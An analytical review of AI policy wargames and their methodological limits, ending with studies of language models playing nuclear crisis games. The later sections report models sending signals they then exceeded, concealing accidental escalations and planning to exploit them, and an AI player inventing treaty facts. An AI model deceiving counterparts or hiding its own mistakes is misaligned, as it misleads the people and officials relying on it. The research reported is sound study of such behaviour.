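RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, people in the United States are angry about job losses from AI and worried about its safety. China runs an influence campaign that exploits this anger, and later physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players found it hard to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack apart, so they struggled to decide who was responsible and what to do in time to be useful.

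Faster intelligence would help only in part, because a protest can be both sincere and foreign-backed. If investigators found that Chinese accounts had spread a story about a planned data centre, they would still have to estimate how many people would have protested anyway. A government would ignore a real grievance if it blamed China for the whole movement, and would miss the preparation for an attack if it treated the movement as purely domestic. Players also concluded that such stories succeed, even when unconvincing, because people already distrust the government and AI companies, but no one in the room could observe the public's reactions.

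The Viral Uplift scenario raises a similar problem with biological weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' advice depended partly on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier", which makes existing biological threats worse, or as a "game changer". They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them.

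Participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. Doctors and laboratories can detect an unusual outbreak without knowing whether AI helped to design the virus, so early warning is useful whichever view of AI is right. It would not settle the dispute over restricting models, because a government could learn of the next outbreak weeks sooner and still not know whether the people who made the virus could have done so without AI.

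### What only the company knows

Much of the evidence that players wanted was privately held. Players in Robot Insurgency noted that most people who can analyse an AI model work for companies, and that the government would need information from whoever owned or operated the affected networks. Evidence was also privately held when Shamir and colleagues used the Day After method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members.

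RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* recommends that governments build the capacity to evaluate advanced AI independently instead of relying on company reports. The Societal Warfare report also calls for more government visibility into AI development. Independent evaluation would have been most useful in Two Moonshots, where the company had a stake in the answer. It would need to start before the company asked for help, because testing takes time and may leave a wide range of possible answers, as METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol did.

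RAND's reports repeat these recommendations, but some of the reports draw on the same games. One synthesis covers 26 games about a possible collapse of social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control, played between June 2025 and February 2026. Cyber Surprise is one of its five scenarios. The report on economic and societal impacts also covers 26 games, played from April 2025 to May 2026, and both reports include a scenario called Business and Civil Society. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games from part of the same period. If two reports make the same recommendation, it may have come from the same players, so their game counts cannot be added together.

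### Advice and wishes

Players only advised the president, so their recommendations are the closest thing to decisions in the record. The table separates what players recommended during the crisis from what they said the government should have had before the crisis began.

| Scenario | What players recommended | What they said the government should have |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Investment and looser energy rules, together with racing or an understanding with China, depending on their beliefs | The ability to verify technical claims and judge whether a lead would last |
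| Robot Insurgency | Confronting China or working with it, depending on whom they suspected, and later attacking the AI agents | Rapid attribution, targeted shutdowns, backup systems and a private channel to China |
| Cyber Surprise | In many cases, sabotage or use of the remaining access to Chinese networks | Prepared plans for protecting infrastructure and coordinating with allies |

The two columns are not always consistent. In Cyber Surprise, players felt they lacked information, yet many still recommended aggressive action. A player who wants better intelligence might act differently with it, or might only feel more comfortable giving the same advice. The facilitator comes closest to distinguishing these cases by asking players at the end to look back at their first recommendation. But by then players know how the crisis developed, and can easily believe they would have used good information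 well.

A better method would be to ask each player, before the second turn, what he would recommend if China had launched the cyberattacks and what he would recommend if it had not. A player who would confront China in one case and cooperate with it in the other badly needs to know which is true, while one who would sabotage LING MAO either way can choose without knowing. The control team could then reveal whether China was responsible and see whether players did as they had predicted.

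Smith and colleagues say that players in future runs of Robot Insurgency may be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly. RAND could give this ability to only some groups to find out how much attribution changes their advice. But if the investigation always named the right culprit, players would never have to decide whether to believe it, and the result would be too optimistic. RAND could also give some groups a method that is right four times in five, and tell them its accuracy, to see whether they still wait for its answer and whether they keep any no-regret measures in place after they receive it.

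## How much the games can show about real decisions

No government has yet had to deal with a rival on the verge of AGI, so nobody can compare the players' choices with real ones. Andrew Reddie, a political scientist who helped design a nuclear crisis game called SIGNAL, sees this as a reason to run more games. He told AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, that for some of the most important questions in international security "there isn't any" data from past events.

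Other ways of studying these questions also have weaknesses. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues point out in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that history covers only the conflicts that happened, that critics fault formal models for assuming rational actors, and that people answering a survey may not take in the scenario. A wargame puts people in a situation that has never occurred, keeps them in it for hours and lets them behave irrationally.

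Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, base their case for wargames on ecological validity, how closely behaviour in a test resembles behaviour outside it. According to Tecott, they give four reasons to expect it from wargames: players become more absorbed than in other kinds of study, experts resemble decision-makers more than a survey sample does, players have to deal with one another, and they face the consequences of their choices. These are mainly advantages over surveys, and Tecott observes that a game can be more realistic than a survey without being realistic enough. Some AI games also lack some of these features. Players in the CSIS games could not change what their opponent did, and players in RAND's *Day After AGI* only gave advice.

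Lin-Greenberg and colleagues think wargames are better at explaining why something happened than at predicting what will happen. Tecott replies that knowing why players attacked should also help people judge when others will attack. Both views are reasonable if the prediction is modest. If players in several different games attack more often after hearing that a rival is ahead, real ministers probably feel the same pressure to attack. But if 60% of players attack, that does not mean a real government would have a 60% chance of attacking.

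### Runs, players and stakes

Organisers almost never repeat a discussion-based game with the same scenario and starting conditions, according to Letchford and colleagues. One run can still show that something is possible. If a team of officials forgets to ask who holds the backup copies of a dangerous model, their ministry has found a gap in its plans and does not need a second run to confirm it, though it would need many more runs to learn how common the mistake is.

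*Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, 2018) proposed online games with enough players for statistical analysis. SIGNAL followed, and thousands of people have played it in hundreds of games. Its designers had to give up some realism to reach that many players. The three countries on its map are abstract, and it lacks a seminar game's contact with professional policymakers. The games with the largest samples may therefore be the least like real cabinet meetings.

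Most players of the AI games were Americans or Europeans, and many had volunteered because they already worked on AI or security. American officials are the right players for a study of how American officials would react. Random assignment makes a comparison between two groups fair even if neither represents the wider world, but it does not ensure that the result holds elsewhere. In Jensen and Valeriano's survey on cyber crises, the Russian respondents did not follow the pattern of the Americans and Israelis. When Americans play China, their choices are evidence of what Americans expect from China.

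Players also lose nothing if they start a nuclear war. Tecott doubts that they think as policymakers would if cities were really at risk. According to a 2026 essay on War on the Rocks, an American national security website, games also give players a strong bias towards action. Organisers can answer that neither group in an experiment faces real stakes, so the lack of stakes cannot explain a difference between the groups. But this assumes that real stakes would affect both groups equally. A minister who might lose a city has more reason than a player to question a confident report, so a game could exaggerate how far a false briefing misleads people. A game could also understate the effect, because fear and exhaustion make careful checking harder in a real crisis.

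### Leading scenarios and facilitators' memories

Organisers can steer players towards an answer, as RAND may have done by bringing up attribution in Robot Insurgency. Letchford and colleagues recommend giving players options that would count against the researchers' hypothesis as well as ones that would support it, and keeping contact between researchers and players to a minimum. In an experiment, a hint in the shared scenario reaches every group equally, but a strong hint can still hide the effect of a briefing. If the scenario makes nearly everyone in both groups attack, the briefing can make almost no difference. One experiment also cannot show whether its result depends on the scenario's particular route to war, so researchers have to repeat it with another scenario.

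The account of Intelligence Rising raises a different problem, because its three facilitators relied partly on memory. People remember striking events better than ordinary ones, so the facilitators' statement that no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns is probably more reliable than their impression of how often teams cheated. Reddie's slides for ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament and conflict, list similar weaknesses in wargaming generally: data collection is often incidental, and organisers tend to keep the data to themselves.

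Facilitators notice things that a list of moves leaves out, such as a long silence before a team agrees to attack. Three facilitators can correct one another, and would do so better if each wrote an account of the game before speaking to the others. Software can record the rest, as the online version of SIGNAL does by logging every move and chat message. In the board version, note-takers can miss important conversations.

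### Teaching players and studying them

Some organisers want both to make players more worried about AI and to learn how people behave, but these aims call for different games. Tecott gives the example that a designer who wants students to take the risk of nuclear escalation more seriously might design a very different game from a researcher studying what causes escalation. Umpires with a lesson in mind may also steer a game towards it without admitting it, or even noticing.

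Suppose the organisers of a game about Norland and Velia want to teach that racing is dangerous. They reward the first team to build AGI, so most teams race, and they make rushed systems fail, so most games end in disaster. The players learn a useful lesson, but if the organisers then report that people race when they compete for AGI, that finding is partly a result of the scoring rule. If the same players return for a second game and act cautiously, the organisers may be measuring how well the first game taught them.

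The game Intelligence Rising assumes fast AI progress. Preparing leaders for rapid change is a good reason to assume this in a training exercise, but not in a study of how often governments fall behind. Telling players about the assumption afterwards cannot undo its effect on their decisions.

A single event can serve both research and teaching if the research comes first. Players would make their main decisions in private, under rules chosen for the study, and the organisers would make those answers final before anyone discussed what the game was meant to teach. The organisers should also publish their planned comparisons in advance. To find out whether the teaching works, they could ask players about AI risk before and after the game, and ask the same questions of people who have not yet played.

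### A study that separates ignorance from error

None of the AI games compared players who lacked a fact with players who had it wrong. A stronger study would vary whether Velia's AI is strong or weak, and whether the briefing given to Norland's players describes that strength correctly, describes it incorrectly or omits it.

Suppose Norland's players decide whether to offer Velia a deal, and the designers have fixed the outcomes so that a deal is the better choice only if Velia is strong. Suppose also that 80% of the players who read that Velia is strong offer a deal, compared with 20% of those who read that it is weak and 60% of those who read nothing about its strength. The table shows how many players make the worse choice.

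| Briefing | Bad choices if Velia is strong | Bad choices if Velia is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20% | 20% |
| Silent | 40% | 60% |
| Wrong | 80% | 80% |

Ignorance raises the share of bad choices by 20 percentage points if Velia is strong and 40 if it is weak. Error raises it by 60 in both cases. A study would need the silent briefing to measure the effect of ignorance and the wrong briefing to measure the effect of error. The organisers would also have to check that players believed the wrong briefing.

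At the first decision, players cannot see the truth, so there are only three groups: those who have read "strong", those who have read "weak" and those who have read neither. Once players see evidence of the truth, it begins to matter, and the study needs all six combinations of what is true and what players have read. For example, if a weak Velia fails to detect a patrol, the organisers can compare how quickly the misinformed and uninformed players change their minds.

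The number of players needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²,

where p and q are the shares of the two groups that make a given choice. The factor 7.85 gives the study 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. Detecting a difference between 36% and 60%, the gap CSIS saw in middle-strength responses, takes about 64 players per group. Detecting one between 50% and 60% takes about 385.

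These players must decide independently. Three groups of 64 make 192 people, and six make 384. If people play in teams of five and each team makes one decision, the study needs five times as many people, 960 for three groups or 1,920 for six. Schneider and colleagues' game about cyber weapons had 580 players. The study would need fewer people if every player made a private decision before their team talked. With 192 people in about 38 teams, the organisers could then detect a gap of that size at the first move. They could also see how often discussion changed people's minds, but they would have too few teams to compare final choices reliably.

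### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

Language models could play far more games than people can, and more cheaply. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

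In every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then stated an intended action, which Payne calls its signal, and chose its actual action. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack, and both sides moved at once. Each model had access to its opponent's signals and moves from the last five turns, and to a longer record of cases in which a nuclear-level move had gone far beyond the signal.

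Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further once nuclear weapons were involved.

| Claude's move | Matched its signal | Went further than its signal |
|---|---|---|
| Up to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward | 84% | 3% |
| Nuclear demonstrations, threats and limited strikes | 27% | 70% |
| Anything more severe | 40% | 60% |

Claude's opponents had this evidence, but Payne finds that they did not adapt to it. They rated Claude's recent signals "highly credible" 51% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-5.2 and 21% for Gemini. They seem to have treated honesty as a general trait without considering whether it depended on the stakes. A record of five turns may have encouraged this, because during a calm period it would have contained mostly honest signals.

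Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level move, the software had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with a move one to three steps more severe. Only the model that had made the move learned that the change was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider telling their opponents, but none did. Some planned to exploit the confusion, and Gemini reasoned that an accident had made it look more willing to take risks than it was.

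The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 correctly noted that Claude's signals were unreliable but attributed this to a tendency to escalate. Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, in which people explain others' actions by their character and overlook their circumstances.

Blaming intent was sometimes reasonable, however. Suppose that in 100 nuclear-level moves, a rival goes beyond its signal 10 times by accident and 50 times on purpose. An opponent that always assumes intent will be right about five in six of these moves. Claude's record was similar. GPT-5.2 went well beyond its signals in only about 10% of its moves, so when it did, an accident was a much more plausible explanation.

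In turn 18 of a game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat but made only a conventional attack. In turn 19, at the end of the game, it chose several tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident turned these into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for not following through, but its last signal matched the move it chose. Payne's rules revealed each signal only after both sides had moved, so a signal could affect a model's reputation but could not warn the opponent of the move that went with it.

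### Whether the rules produced the escalation

Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, and none chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The rules favoured escalation, because the side that made the more severe move gained territory and a large enough lead ended the game. The scenarios also discouraged restraint. In one, each side was told that its opponent was preparing a nuclear strike and that failing to act first meant certain destruction.

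That scenario gave both sides an alarming report that might be false. In one game, Claude noticed that another part of its briefing rated the intelligence as only moderately reliable, and it began by pulling its forces back. In another, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. No models played the same game without the report, so the difference between these games does not show how much the report contributed to either choice.

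The War on the Rocks essay describes a game with a different result. AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. In the first version, they set their own goals and avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used.

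The essay suggests that models may escalate because of the objective they are given. Ankit Panda and Reddie instead think models escalate because their training text contains much more about coercion than about calming a crisis. The essay acknowledges that a few runs of each version are not enough to show which explanation is right. Unlike the players in Payne's game, those in the first two versions also had no set objective and could propose any move instead of choosing from a menu. Four versions would separate the effects of these two differences: a set objective with a menu, a set objective with free moves, no set objective with a menu, and no set objective with free moves.

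*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game at George Mason University in which 15 officers from 12 NATO countries played against an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT acting as Russia. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The AI combined coast guard patrols, legal claims, export bans and staged video, but it never made a nuclear threat. Wolfe names the penalty for escalation in the AI's instructions as a likely cause of this restraint.

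Wolfe also suggests that models trained on a broad range of text tend towards measured, consensus-style answers. Panda and Reddie use training text to explain the opposite behaviour. Training text could contribute to both, but the explanation would need to say when it makes a model cautious and when it makes one aggressive. The incentives in the games' rules are a simpler explanation for the results of all three studies, although they cannot explain everything. In Payne's games without a deadline, the scoring was the same for every model, but Claude won every game against another model and GPT-5.2 lost every one.

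GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with deadlines and lost all four without them. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. GPT-5.2's moves are better evidence that its behaviour changed, since their average severity on Payne's scale rose from 78 without deadlines to 200 with them. But the scenarios with deadlines also described graver threats, and Payne acknowledges that the study cannot fully separate their effects from those of the deadlines.

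### What model runs can say about people

Running a model many times does not make it more like a person. If a model attacks in 70% of cases and officials would attack in 40%, a thousand runs will put the estimate between about 67% and 73%. The War on the Rocks essay compares this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Using several models helps show where they disagree, but they may share a bias because they were trained on much of the same text. In the Stanford comparison, changing the descriptions of players also did not change the models' decisions when it should have.

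Experts can only partly check how realistic a game is. Four specialists on Russia reviewed the George Mason game, and some found the AI more logical and measured than the Kremlin. The specialists could judge whether its moves were plausible, but nobody knows what Russia would have done about that platform. Wolfe concludes that the accuracy of such behaviour is inherently difficult to validate.

An AI player can also make up facts. In the same game, the AI offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas that Russia does not sell to Poland, and based a "safety zone" on a treaty that does not provide for one. A supervisor was checking for obvious errors, but the treaty claim still reached the players, and the Latvian officer had to correct it. In a study of false beliefs, such an error could give the control group a false belief the organisers had not planned.

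Model runs are direct evidence of how the models behave, which matters if governments let such systems advise them in a crisis. For people, the runs only suggest hypotheses. Payne's games suggest two that researchers could test in a closed game with human players. Like the models, people may judge a rival's honesty by its behaviour in quiet periods and be surprised when the stakes rise, and they may keep quiet about their own accidents. To test the second, organisers could give half the teams a private line to their opponent and see whether those teams admit to accidents more often, and whether the opponent believes them.

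Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues suggest using data from human games to calibrate and test models of conflict, and the same approach would work for language models. Researchers could run the study of right, wrong and silent briefings with people, adjust a model until it reproduced the results for the right and silent briefings, and then have it predict the results for the wrong one, which it had not been adjusted to fit. If its predictions were correct in several different scenarios, the researchers would have some reason to use it for similar questions before recruiting players.
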